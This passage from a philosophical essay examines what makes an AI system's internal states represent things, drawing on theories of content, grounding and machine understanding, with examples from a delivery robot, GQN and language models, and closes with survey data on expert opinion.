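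In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) calls the question of what determines what a representation is about the "content question". He admits that it has no agreed answer, even though psychology depends on the idea of mental representation. He sets aside consciousness and beliefs and deals with simpler states, such as those that adjust your gait as you walk down a busy street. A robot's scene vector is more like these states than like a person's understanding of a story in Chinese.

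### How much a unit's firing reveals about a door

A single number is easier to work with than a whole vector. Suppose a delivery robot with a camera drives down a corridor towards a door that is closed half the time. One unit in its neural network (one activation, that is) fires with probability 0.9 if the door is closed and 0.1 if it is open, where "fires" just means that the number rises above some level. When the unit fires, a controller later in the network sends the robot on a detour. The network learned all this in training, from rewards for quick deliveries. I(R;Z), the mutual information between the unit R and the door Z, measures how much the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

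$$I(R;Z) = H(R) - H(R \mid Z)$$

H(R) is the entropy of R, which is the average surprise, in bits, at finding out whether the unit fires. Overall it fires half the time, like a fair coin landing heads, so H(R) is 1 bit. H(R|Z) is the average surprise that remains once the state of the door is fixed:

$$H(R \mid Z) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The unit therefore carries about 0.53 bits about the door. A perfect detector would carry 1 bit, and a unit that fired at random would carry none. The calculation does not depend on anyone knowing or interpreting anything, which is why Yetman (2025) defines information this way in *Representation in large language models*.

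Mutual information is far too common to be representational content. It is also symmetrical, so the door carries 0.53 bits about the unit, yet nobody thinks the door represents the robot's network. Nor does it distinguish correct representation from misrepresentation. If we rewire the unit to fire mostly when the door is open instead of closed, and leave the controller unchanged, the unit will still carry 0.53 bits about the door, but the robot will drive into closed doors and take detours around open ones.

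Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, illustrate why representing something takes more than carrying information about it. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image reaches to the left for things on the right, yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as before. If carrying information were enough, we could not call this a misrepresentation, and we would also have to say that green leaves represent past sunlight.

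The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with a stricter notion of information. On this notion, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state carries the information that the door is closed only if the door is certain to be closed when the state occurs, given suitable background conditions. One in ten of the robot unit's firings happens at an open door, so the unit fails this test unless the background conditions, such as good light and a clean lens, rule out every misfire. The strict notion also leaves no room for error, since a state that guarantees a closed door can never be wrong about it. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it carried information about by the end of a learning period, even if it later occurs when that thing is absent.

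### What the state is for

Dretske also held that a state represents a closed door if learning gave it a role in controlling behaviour because it indicated closed doors. The robot's unit plausibly qualifies. During training, the connection from the unit to the detour grew stronger because detours led to better results when the unit fired, and they did so because the door was usually closed at those moments. The unit's correlation with the door therefore helps explain the network's wiring. This removes the awkward symmetry between the unit and the door, because nothing similar explains the door's behaviour.

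Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looked instead at whatever uses the state, which she called its consumer. Her theory is one of a family called teleosemantics. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a critique of loose talk about representation in machine learning, explain that these theories tie content to function. A state has its content because states of that kind helped to guide successful behaviour in the past. On Millikan's approach, we find the content by asking what must be true for the consumer to succeed in the normal way. The controller's detour succeeds in that way when the door is closed, so the unit's firing means that the door is closed.

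Dretske's and Millikan's answers can differ when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that hitting a closed door damages the robot, while an unnecessary detour wastes ten seconds. Training might then produce a unit that fires at every closed door and at 80% of open ones. The unit carries only about 0.11 bits of information about whether a door is closed, and four in nine of its firings are false alarms, so on Dretske's account it is hard to say what it reliably indicates. On Millikan's account, it still means that the door is closed, but it is often wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), which argues that the internal states of language models can be about the world, mentions similar behavior in prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator.

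Shea's theory considers both a state's relations to the world and how the system uses that state. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly, in varied circumstances, and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. Getting parcels to the right room is a task function for the robot. A state's content comes from the relation to the world that the system exploits in performing the task. That relation may be a correlation, as with the unit and the door, or a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Shea's examples include a rat's map of its surroundings in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation.

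Structural correspondences are as easy to find as correlations. We could pair any twenty states of the robot's network with twenty rooms in any order, and call two states "adjacent" whenever their rooms are adjacent. The states would then match the building perfectly, but we would have learned nothing about the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that philosophers have long known that such a mapping is not enough for content. Shea requires the system's own processing to depend on the relation among the states, as it would if a planner found short routes by moving between states that are close together.

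The view that part of a vector's content lies in how it relates to other vectors suits learned vectors rather well, because rotating all of GQN's vectors together changes their individual numbers but preserves the relations among them. On this view, a vector can have content even if its 57th number has no meaning by itself.

### Criteria for activations

Philosophers have recently turned these ideas into conditions that researchers can check in a trained network. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* focuses mainly on how language models represent properties such as a word's grammatical gender, but its three criteria apply just as well to the robot. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property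 for some input.

We can calculate the information as above. To test for use, we can force the unit to fire at an open door and see whether the robot takes the detour. Researchers ran a similar test on Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in a board game, by altering its activations to see whether its next move changed. To test for misrepresentation, however, we must already know what the unit is supposed to do, because measuring the unit can't show that firing at an open door is an error.

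Yetman proposes four conditions. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if they all hold:

- Information: R carries information about z, so that I(R;z) is greater than zero.
- Exploitability: the system can use this information in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto meets this condition if its owner can navigate with it, but not if its owner can only soak up spilled milk with it.
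- Behaviour: using the information enables robust behaviour related to z, which means behaviour that would survive small changes in the circumstances.
- Role: R is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

The last condition prevents everything that carries information about something from counting as a representation of it. A printed map also carries information about the ink the factory had in stock, but nobody navigating with the map acts in a way that relates to the ink, so the map doesn't represent it.

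Unlike Harding, Yetman does not tie representation to a single task. Owning a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from any part of the city to any other, and he thinks we lose this explanation if the map only "represents for the trip from Union Station". He has a point about maps, but for GQN it seems useful to mention the task. The generator needs information about the lamp to draw the shadows, while a controller that reaches for a ball does not. The same numbers might represent the lamp for drawing but not for reaching, and saying only that the vector represents the lamp would leave this out.

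Yetman also drops misrepresentation from the list. Harding includes it because, like Shea, she wants correct representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything on its own. Someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while someone whose map has only the highways right will do perfectly well if they stay on the highways. Since success and failure depend on how the system uses a representation, he sees no need to look for misrepresentation when deciding whether something is a representation. He adds that knowledge can't be false, yet we wouldn't conclude that it isn't representational. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes conditions for crediting language models with beliefs, also treats Harding's misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

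These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The highway map is itself wrong, since it misrepresents most of the city. The point about knowledge is not decisive either, because what a person knows is usually something they could have believed falsely. Yetman's list may work well enough as a practical test without the criterion, but a theory of what the unit is about still has to explain why firing at an open door is a mistake rather than just something the unit does.

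### A unit that nothing reads

Suppose the robot's network had a spare unit that also fired with probability 0.9 at a closed door and 0.1 at an open one. This unit would also carry 0.53 bits of information about the door. But if nothing later in the network used its output, the robot would behave exactly the same without it.

If carrying information is enough for representation, the spare unit represents the door as well as the other unit does. Baker and colleagues call this the first level of talk about representation and report that it is fairly common in machine learning. Their second level requires information that is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that other parts of the system could easily use, and preferably both. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, but they fail the format condition because the brain has to do a lot more processing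 before it can use this information. The spare unit meets both conditions, because the state of the door matters to deliveries and other parts of the system could easily read a single on-off signal. Only the third level excludes the spare unit, because it requires the system to use the state that carries the information. Baker and colleagues don't say which level is correct, and think each suits different research.

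Dretske would deny the spare unit content because learning never recruited it to control anything, Millikan because it has no consumer, and Shea because its correlation with the door doesn't help explain how parcels arrive. It also fails Harding's use criterion, since nothing uses it. The unit fails Yetman's conditions on behaviour and role too, but that shouldn't prove that it represents nothing, because he offers his four conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. Yet he relies on the same kind of failure when he says that the map doesn't represent the ink. To avoid finding representation everywhere, he seems to need the role condition, or something close to it, to be necessary.

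The philosopher Robert Cummins and colleagues defend a different idea, unexploited content, which is content a representation has before its system can use it. The best argument for this comes from learning. The representation network was already frozen when the controller of GQN's arm learned to reach the ball, so it is natural to say that the controller learned to use something already in the vector. If the vector represented the ball's position only once the controller began to use it, we can't explain the learning by saying that the vector already represented the position.

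A defender of Dretske or Millikan can answer that information does explain the learning. The vector carried information about where the ball was, and that information became content when the controller came to depend on it. I(R;Z) is the same before and after this change, so nothing mysterious has to appear. This seems right for a single on-off unit. It is less satisfying for a map-like state, which may have much organised structure that a system learns to use gradually. GQN also isn't a pure case of unused information becoming content, because its generator had been using the vector to draw the ball from the beginning.

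The spare unit can mislead anyone who studies the network from outside because, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a probe may extract information that the network doesn't use. If the robot's two units misfire independently, a probe that reads both will get about 0.74 bits of information on the door, whereas the robot acts on 0.53. Researchers could then predict the door better from the robot's activations than its controller can, but they would be wrong to credit the robot with all of that information.

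### A closed door or a pattern of pixels

It isn't obvious that even the unit the controller reads represents "the door is closed". The door affects the unit only through light, the camera and an image. If the network is deterministic, the image X completely determines whether the unit fires, so H(R|X) is zero and the unit carries a full bit about the image, compared with 0.53 bits about the door. If a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, no state in a deterministic network would represent anything beyond the network's input.

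Baker and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the brain. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. We could say that such a cell represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture, and correlation alone gives us no reason to prefer one of the three.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when a dog is present, but a horse in poor light also causes it. We want to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong. But it correlates even better with "dog or horse in poor light", and if that is its content, it is never wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because every error can be made correct by adding its cause to the content with an "or".

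A life-size photograph of a closed door would presumably have made the robot's unit fire during training too, if anyone had shown the robot one. So perhaps the unit indicated in training only that there was a closed door or a good photograph of one, which is awkward for Dretske's appeal to the learning period.

Looking at consumers and tasks helps settle whether the vector represents a closed door or a pattern of pixels. In training, closed doors produced many different patterns of pixels, because the robot saw them in bright and dim light, from near and far, and in many colours. The successful detours all had a closed door in common. If someone covers an open doorway with a photograph of a closed door, the pixels will be the same as for a real one, but the detour will waste time. Shea also concludes that the vector represents the closed door, by describing the task in terms of the world,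 as getting to another room, and asking which correlation directly explains how the robot manages it. The correlation with pixels explains this only because the pixels correlate with the door being closed.

This rules out the pixels as what the unit represents, but it leaves more than one answer. Every closed door in training was also a blocked path and a place where a detour saved time. Suppose that someone leaves a trolley in an open doorway and the unit fires. The unit is wrong if it means "the door is closed" but right if it means "the way is blocked". Including some trolleys in the training set might have settled this, but no training set separates every possible meaning, and on Dennett's view no further fact decides the remaining cases. Shea, too, aims only for an appropriate amount of determinacy. A little vagueness is tolerable, since we accept the same vagueness about whether a dog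 waiting at a door thinks of it as closed or as blocked.

The content of the robot's unit may also not match any English phrase. In a 2026 Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that an AI system's states may have partly or wholly "alien" contents, because its training and standards of success differ so much from ours. The unit might stand for a class of situations that matter for deliveries but that no human language has a word for. A probe trained on the label "closed door" would then find only the part of the unit's content that overlaps with that label.

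The claim that the scene vector represents objects, and not only regularities among images, is harder to defend for GQN than for the robot, which bumps into things. GQN's training scored only the images and did not depend on whether anyone could walk through the room. One can still argue that only a state that tracked the objects could predict so many new views, and that training therefore selected the state for tracking them.

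### Swampman and the training run

Theories that base a state's content on its history face a challenge from a thought experiment that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. This copy, called Swampman, behaves just as the original person would, but evolution didn't shape its brain and it has never learned anything. On a strictly historical theory, its states are therefore about nothing, which is hard to believe because it can walk around furniture without bumping into it.

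As Landau and Keren report, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. They would acquire content once it began to interact with its surroundings and feedback stabilised what worked. The functions that content depends on can therefore come from learning within a lifetime, not only from evolution. This matters for AI because artificial neural networks did not evolve by natural selection. If only natural selection could give a state a function, no scene vector would be about anything.

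We can construct a Swampman for networks too. Suppose someone fills a network with random weights and, by a fantastic coincidence, gets exactly the weights of the trained delivery robot. It would drive just as well. Every probe and every intervention would give the same results in both networks. Yet on a historical theory the unit in the trained robot represents the door, and the unit in the lucky one doesn't. Shea's remedy wouldn't obviously help the lucky network either, since if its weights stay fixed it never learns from feedback. (Ordinary copies of a trained network are less puzzling, because they have their weights as a result of the original's training.)

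If history matters in this way, experiments on a network's activations can't establish what the activations are about unless researchers also know how the network came to be as it is. Researchers, or at least the company that trained the network, usually know this, whereas nobody has a full record of how a rat's brain evolved. People who find the verdict on the lucky network absurd will prefer a theory based on current use, such as Harding's, but they then need another way to explain why a given firing counts as a mistake.

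Training differs from natural selection in that it repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network, while evolution works on populations of organisms that reproduce. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that networks more clearly undergo something like learning than the relevant kind of selection, and they rely on theories for which learning is enough. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires a history of selection that has given a state the function of carrying its information. In the blog post they explain that some internal states survive training because the information they carry contributes to success. That seems close enough to natural selection for these theories, which used evolution because it explains why a state is there by what the state carries information about, and training can do that too.

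### Whether training can connect vectors to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière developed this idea to answer what they call the vector grounding problem, the successor to Harnad's symbol grounding problem for systems that compute with vectors. A language model learns from text, so they ask whether its vectors can be about rainstorms or uranium, or only about patterns in text, regardless of how human readers interpret them.

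Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera is not enough to connect a network's representations to things in the world, a connection they call referential grounding. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of such recordings to predict the next few seconds from the ones before. The network would link the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. This is sensorimotor grounding, which connects one internal representation to others. But the network has only ever predicted recordings, and we can still ask what connects any of these representations to footballs.

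They think a state must meet two conditions to represent something in the world. First, it must carry information about that thing, though the information may arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Second, the state must have acquired the function of carrying that information through selection or learning. They argue that language models can meet this second condition when developers train them further to give answers that people judge to be true, because success then depends on how the world is and not only on which word usually comes next.

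Surprisingly, CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, fails in their view because nothing in its training tests it against the world. The language model inside the robot system SayCan also fails. It breaks a spoken request into steps for other software to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the model. They have little doubt that an agent Hill and colleagues built in 2020 succeeds. It explored a simulated room, learned the names of unfamiliar objects ("This is a dax"), and received rewards for picking up the one it was asked for. They also consider recent robot models that learn from images, language and movements together promising candidates, because training preserves some of their internal states for helping to choose actions that work.

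If we apply the same conditions to the systems described earlier, we find that a state's readability is a poor guide to whether it is grounded. MuZero's hidden state is the hardest to read, but the results of actual play shaped it during training. There is a good case that it is about the game, since Coelho Mollo and Millière count games as small worlds with their own standards of success. The case is weaker for V-JEPA 2, which learned to predict its own embeddings from video and so is rather like the network that predicts recordings.

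GQN's robot arm is a mixed case because rewards for reaching the ball shaped the controller but not the frozen representation network. In that respect the network resembles the language model in SayCan. On Dretske's view this may not matter, since the controller came to use the vector because of what it indicated. If the vector itself must have been shaped for carrying information about the ball, its content has to come from the earlier training on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough, especially in restricted domains such as board games, where a state that tracks the board helps predict the next move. GQN's simulated rooms, with a few coloured objects, are arguably restricted enough.

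Not everyone accepts the argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem is unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the blog post, points to the simple feedback controllers that keep a machine at a steady speed or temperature. Engineers tune the internal states of these controllers, like those of neural networks, to guide behaviour successfully. People judge the success in both cases, so it is unclear why a neural network should be different.

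One could reply that a well-tuned controller has a tiny amount of content. Müller would answer that the controller has its function only because of us. The theories in this section explain how a state can acquire a function from training, but they don't really settle whether a function that serves an engineer's goal belongs to the machine or to the engineer. The mutual information I(R;Z), the wiring and the training history are the same under either answer.

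Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not addressing whether these models understand language "or anything at all", and that a state with content of its own might be a step towards understanding but is not enough for it. Cells in the visual cortex can represent edges correctly or incorrectly, but no cell understands what an edge is. Similarly, the robot's unit could represent the door, and misrepresent it one time in ten, without the robot understanding anything about doors.

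## Arguments about what understanding requires beyond representation

Philosophers disagree about what a system needs, beyond representing the world, to understand it. Proposals range from a model that predicts well for the right reasons to conscious awareness of a meaning. GQN's scene vector, which is useful but can't be interpreted by inspection, is a fair test of all these proposals.

Good results alone don't show understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) illustrates this with a toy case in which a program receives the words "red circle on the sea" and has to produce the picture, using only three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds. The program will always get the picture right by matching the words to one of 27 possible combinations, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the words.

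A program can pass some tests of understanding by relying on word associations. *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a December 2021 column in Quanta Magazine, describes a test in which a program must work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster". A language model can get this right just because sports cars are associated with speed in the texts it was trained on. Models had reached about 90% on a large set of such sentences, but they did much worse than people when they had to get a sentence right both with "faster" and with "slower".

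### A model that predicts for the right reasons

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, tries to say what Havlík's picture program lacks. On his account, an agent understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- It contains a model of the target that is good enough for the agent's purposes.
- The model tracks the property and doesn't just memorise examples of it.
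- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions about the property.

To make memorising precise, Freeborn uses the length of the shortest description of something, in bits. If D is the training data and H is a hypothesis about it, H captures a pattern only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

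Here L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D|H) is the length of the data we still have to list once we know the hypothesis, and L(D) is the length of the data listed item by item. For addition on a clock with 113 hours, a table of all the answers has 12,769 entries, but the rule "add, then keep the remainder after dividing by 113" fits on one line and leaves nothing to list. Freeborn trained a small network on 60% of the pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right but kept failing on the others, as a table of the training pairs would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100%.

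A short description can still capture the wrong pattern. If the doors in a delivery robot's training were closed only at night, its network might learn to respond to darkness rather than to closed doors. Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test, in which we change things that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting, and check that the predictions stay about the same.

GQN does fairly well by this standard. It predicted new views of rooms that were not in its training data, so it can't have looked them up, and the camera coordinates and pixels link its vector to the rooms in a fixed way. Its understanding would be limited to how a few coloured objects look from different positions. For the arm, we also have to count moving left as a prediction that the ball is on the left, which seems a small stretch.

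Freeborn requires that the links be in place when the system is deployed and work without outside help. On this view, understanding usually belongs to the whole system, from camera to motors, and not to the network alone. A probe that researchers train afterwards can be evidence about the system but does not add to its understanding.

One of Freeborn's examples shows how hard this rule is to apply. He trained a network on points in space, each paired with a number that is zero on the surface of a doughnut. The surface the network learned has one hole, although the training data had no labels for holes. A separate routine extracts this surface and computes the number of holes. The main text counts the routine as part of the agent, but a footnote calls the extraction step a tool of the human investigator. If the footnote is right, the network has learned a function with the right shape, but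 nothing in the agent derives the number of holes, so by the fourth condition the agent doesn't understand that property.

GQN's mazes raise the same problem. The original generator is part of GQN, so GQN can derive what a maze looks like from inside. The researchers later added another generator, which drew mazes from above. By Freeborn's conditions, then, GQN doesn't understand the overhead map, even though people can get it out of GQN's vector.

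Freeborn deliberately sets a low standard for understanding. He doesn't claim to analyse the ordinary concept, and he assumes that a machine's internal states can be about things. A thermostat seems to meet this standard, because its metal strip tracks temperature through a stable link and the thermostat responds to that temperature. He could reply that understanding comes in degrees and that the thermostat has almost none, but anyone who finds it absurd to credit a thermostat with any understanding will want a stricter standard.

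### Fractured understanding

Freeborn contrasts what networks learn with an ideal of scientific understanding that is expressed in symbols others can check, derives what we observe from something more basic, and covers many cases with a few principles. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations. Kepler derived its positions from an elliptical orbit, and Newton derived that orbit from a law of gravity that also covers the motion of cannonballs.

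Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is that deep learning systems often have real understanding but typically fall short of this ideal in five ways. GQN and V-JEPA 2 provide examples of several of them:

- **Symbolic misalignment:** the network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of its subject. No single number in GQN's vector has to stand for an object's position.
- **Non-reducibility:** the network has a patchwork of mappings that each work locally, where a physicist would have a few general principles.
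- **Local fracturing:** a small change in the input can move the network from one patch to another and change its behaviour abruptly. V-JEPA 2's sensitivity to camera position may be a mild case.
- **Proxy-dependent fragmentation:** the network learns regularities that hold only in its training data. GQN's habit of drawing some unfamiliar red spheres as cylinders may be an example.
- **Representational fragmentation:** the network mixes together factors that would be more useful apart. The large version of GQN may be an example.

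Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can fit their data in many ways, most of them patchworks. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to find a patchwork first. Once the patchwork scores well, the training goal provides little pressure to replace it. The clock-arithmetic network did find the general rule, but a simple rule existed, and its training favoured simpler solutions by penalising large weights.

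This explains how one system can succeed at something difficult and fail at something easy. But the direct evidence for the hypothesis is limited. Freeborn's four worked examples are small, and he finds some real understanding in each. For fragmentation in larger systems, he relies mainly on other people's findings, such as a study by Nikankin and colleagues in which language models did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb. He also allows exceptions, so a network with a unified model wouldn't refute his hypothesis. And he thinks most human understanding is fragmented too, so fragmentation alone doesn't distinguish a machine's understanding from a person's.

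### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into particular facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding replaces a store of separate facts with a compact mechanism that produces them.

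Beckmann and Queloz's main example of a concept is a pattern of activations that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The pattern responds to the Golden Gate Bridge under many descriptions, in several languages and in pictures, and it responds to nothing else as strongly. It also affects what the model writes. Beckmann and Queloz add that a true concept must allow for incorrect use, relying on Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about training.

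We can ask whether GQN has concepts, as others have asked about language models. The consistent direction for colour in its tidier version looks like the beginning of a concept. The red spheres that came out as cylinders suggest that this concept wasn't fully separate from shape. The large version may have concepts in a form that nobody has found, or it may work without them.

GQN does better on facts. Its vector encodes which objects are in the room and where they are, though nothing moved in the room experiments, so there were no changes to track. As for principles, the generator gets perspective, shadows and hidden objects mostly right. It might do this with a compact mechanism for projecting a scene onto an image, or with thousands of tricks that each work only in particular cases. Either could produce accurate pictures, so we can't tell from the pictures which one it uses.

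Beckmann and Queloz also find that the same model often uses both sophisticated and crude mechanisms. They therefore ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task, rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

Freeborn mentions another approach, by Tamir and Shech, who propose indicators of machine understanding that need not occur together and can vary between systems and tasks. An indicator is evidence of understanding and need not be part of it. Philosophers often cite success in new cases and related tasks, keeping only the relevant information, and organising that information well. Even within GQN, these don't always occur together. Its vector was good enough for a second task, reaching for the ball, but may have lost some of the information relevant to that task. The version of GQN that learned fastest had the least visible organisation.

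### Conscious grasp of meaning

None of these standards mentions experience, which Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022) consider the main part of understanding. In *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, they argue that understanding in the strong sense requires a subject that grasps a meaning and is aware of its own representation. In their view, a system that only follows rules doesn't understand, whether a programmer wrote the rules or the system learned them from data.

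They apply this directly to learned vectors. They accept that a language model learns a representation of what words mean, but argue that the meaning itself is a quale, a felt quality, which people perceive and the machine does not. On this view GQN understands nothing, and a perfect tool for reading its vector would only give us more to perceive. If GQN were aware of what its vector meant, it wouldn't matter whether we could read it.

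As evidence, Garrido-Merchán and Blanco describe a network that correctly identifies a photograph of a panda. After someone adds faint noise, the photograph still looks like a panda to people, but the network calls it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. This is good evidence that the network relied on the wrong features, but little evidence about whether it has experience. They acknowledge that training can make networks resist such attacks. If a resistant network still wouldn't understand pandas, then the original network's mistake can't show that it didn't understand them.

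Garrido-Merchán and Blanco mainly argue that we can explain everything AI systems do without supposing that they understand. Searle made much the same argument about robots, and both arguments face the objection that neurons might explain a dog's behaviour just as completely. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco suspect that we can't explain human behaviour without supposing that people understand, but they leave that question aside.

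Havlík reports Anders Søgaard's opposing argument that consciousness can't be necessary for understanding language, because people sometimes understand language unconsciously. A defender of conscious grasp could reasonably answer that such people are conscious beings who could become aware of what they had understood, but this weakens the requirement from actual awareness to the capacity for it. Søgaard's observation also leaves open whether something that was never conscious of anything could understand.

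The table applies each standard to GQN's vector, and counts reading it with a tool as legibility.

| Standard | What it demands | Must the vector be legible? | Verdict on GQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeborn's four conditions | A model that tracks a real pattern, has stable links to the target and yields predictions | No | Yes, for how simple rooms look |
| Conceptual understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | One internal state for the many appearances of a thing | No, but researchers usually find such states by reading them | Partly in the tidier version, unclear in the large one |
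| State-of-the-world understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | Particular facts, kept up to date | No | Mostly yes for facts about layout, little test of change |
| Principled understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | A compact mechanism behind many facts | No | Unknown |
| Separate indicators | Success in new cases, relevant information, good organisation | No | Mixed |
| Ideal of scientific understanding (Freeborn) | Explicit symbols, derivation from something more basic, a few general principles | Yes, in effect | No |
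| Conscious grasp (Garrido-Merchán and Blanco) | A subject's awareness of meaning | No | No |

### Legibility as part of understanding and as evidence for it

People who worry that nobody can read a machine's internal states may be claiming either that a system doesn't understand unless people can read its states, or that people can't tell whether it understands unless they can read them.

A variation on the arm experiment separates these claims. Suppose DeepMind had deleted GQN's generator once the arm had learned to reach for the ball. The arm would have moved exactly as before, because its controller uses only the vector, but people could no longer have turned the vector into pictures. If legibility were part of understanding, deleting a file the arm never uses would have removed some of its understanding, and training a new decoder would have restored it. That is very hard to believe.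 The deletion would instead have reduced our evidence about whether the arm understands.

The first claim is more plausible about science. Other scientists cannot check, criticise or build on a theory that only one machine can use, and Freeborn gives this as a reason for valuing explicit symbols. But this reason concerns what a scientific community understands, and the machine might still understand something the community doesn't. Fenoglio's view of meaning as a public practice also makes human interpretation essential, but for a different reason, since on that view an uninterpreted vector has no content.

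Freeborn's work on planetary orbits might seem to favour legibility for its own sake. A network that predicted a planet's longitude and latitude directly from the time learned only a patchwork. When he made the network work with the few quantities that define an elliptical orbit, it tracked the motion more robustly. Any astronomer could read those quantities. They helped because planets move in near-ellipses, however, and they would have helped just as much if no astronomer had ever thought of them. (He admits that, with so much of the answer built in, it is debatable how far the understanding belongs to the network.)

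The second claim is closer to the truth but too strong, because we can learn a good deal without reading a system's states. For example, we can change the lighting, withhold red spheres from training and see what the system does with one, or test whether its predictions are consistent with one another. Reading the states helps most when two mechanisms would produce the same behaviour, as with the clock-arithmetic network when it is tested only on pairs from its training data.

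Researchers' failure to interpret a system's internal state is weak evidence that the system doesn't understand. Researchers recognised the Golden Gate Bridge pattern because they already had a concept of the bridge. If another pattern grouped things in a way no human language does, they might dismiss it as noise, even if it played the same kind of role in the model's processing.

### The comparison with human brains

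The parity argument is a common defence of systems whose internal states people can't read. A chess grandmaster understands chess and stores that knowledge in the brain, but neither the grandmaster nor an opponent can read the activity of the neurons that store it. If unreadable internal states don't prevent a person from understanding, they shouldn't prevent a machine from understanding either.

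This answers the objection that a system can't understand because nobody can read its activations, but it doesn't show that the system does understand. The chemical state of a stomach is also hard to read, and that is no reason to think stomachs understand anything. In some ways, machines are easier to study than brains. Beckmann and Queloz point out that researchers can measure, copy and alter a language model's internal workings much more precisely and completely.

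One reply is that we don't need to read the grandmaster's neurons because we can ask the grandmaster. People can usually tell us what they understand and give reasons for it. The grandmaster can tell us that a move is bad because it leaves the king exposed, and can respond if we disagree. GQN's arm can only reach, so it can't explain itself in this way. This view requires a readable account of the content, even if the neural code remains obscure.

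Reporting and justifying are different abilities, and some understanding seems to involve neither. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist catching a ball. The physicist could write down Newton's equations but is unlikely to be using them in the fraction of a second before the catch, so the physicist's report would probably not describe what guides the hand. Freeborn calls this tacit understanding and thinks most human understanding is like it. He also mentions honeybees, which dance to show other bees the direction and distance of nectar. A bee can make this report but cannot defend it if another bee doubts it.

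Engineers could train a language module to turn the arm's vector into sentences such as "the ball is red and on the left". GQN's generator already does something similar with pictures. If researchers attach the module only to study the arm, it is their instrument, but if it is part of the arm's normal operation, its reports count among the arm's abilities by Freeborn's rule. Even then, the arm could not justify anything. Its reports would also need to connect with what the camera had seen, and the arm would have to be able to withdraw a report when someone showed that it was wrong.

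The reply therefore works for the kind of understanding we expect of a scientist or a teacher, but not as a general requirement, unless we are prepared to say that the physicist's hand shows no understanding of how balls move. It does point to a real difference in our evidence. We hardly ever need to look inside people, because we have their reports and our own experience of being a person. If an arm can't report anything, looking inside it may be one of the few ways to learn more than we can from watching it move.

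### How divided the experts are

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the 2020 PhilPapers Survey from 15 October to 16 November of that year. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* lists the question on Searle's thought experiment as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" The organisers put each of the 60 additional questions, including this one, to a random sixth of the respondents and let the others answer if they wished, so about 1,100 people typically saw each one.

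According to a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *what philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% of respondents thought that the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% thought that it does. But the question didn't ask separately about the man and the whole system, a distinction the systems reply depends on. Someone could also answer "doesn't understand" and still think that a robot with a camera understands.

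Researchers who build language systems were more evenly divided. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP) from May to June 2022. Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether "some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ...". The results cover the 327 of 480 respondents who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion.

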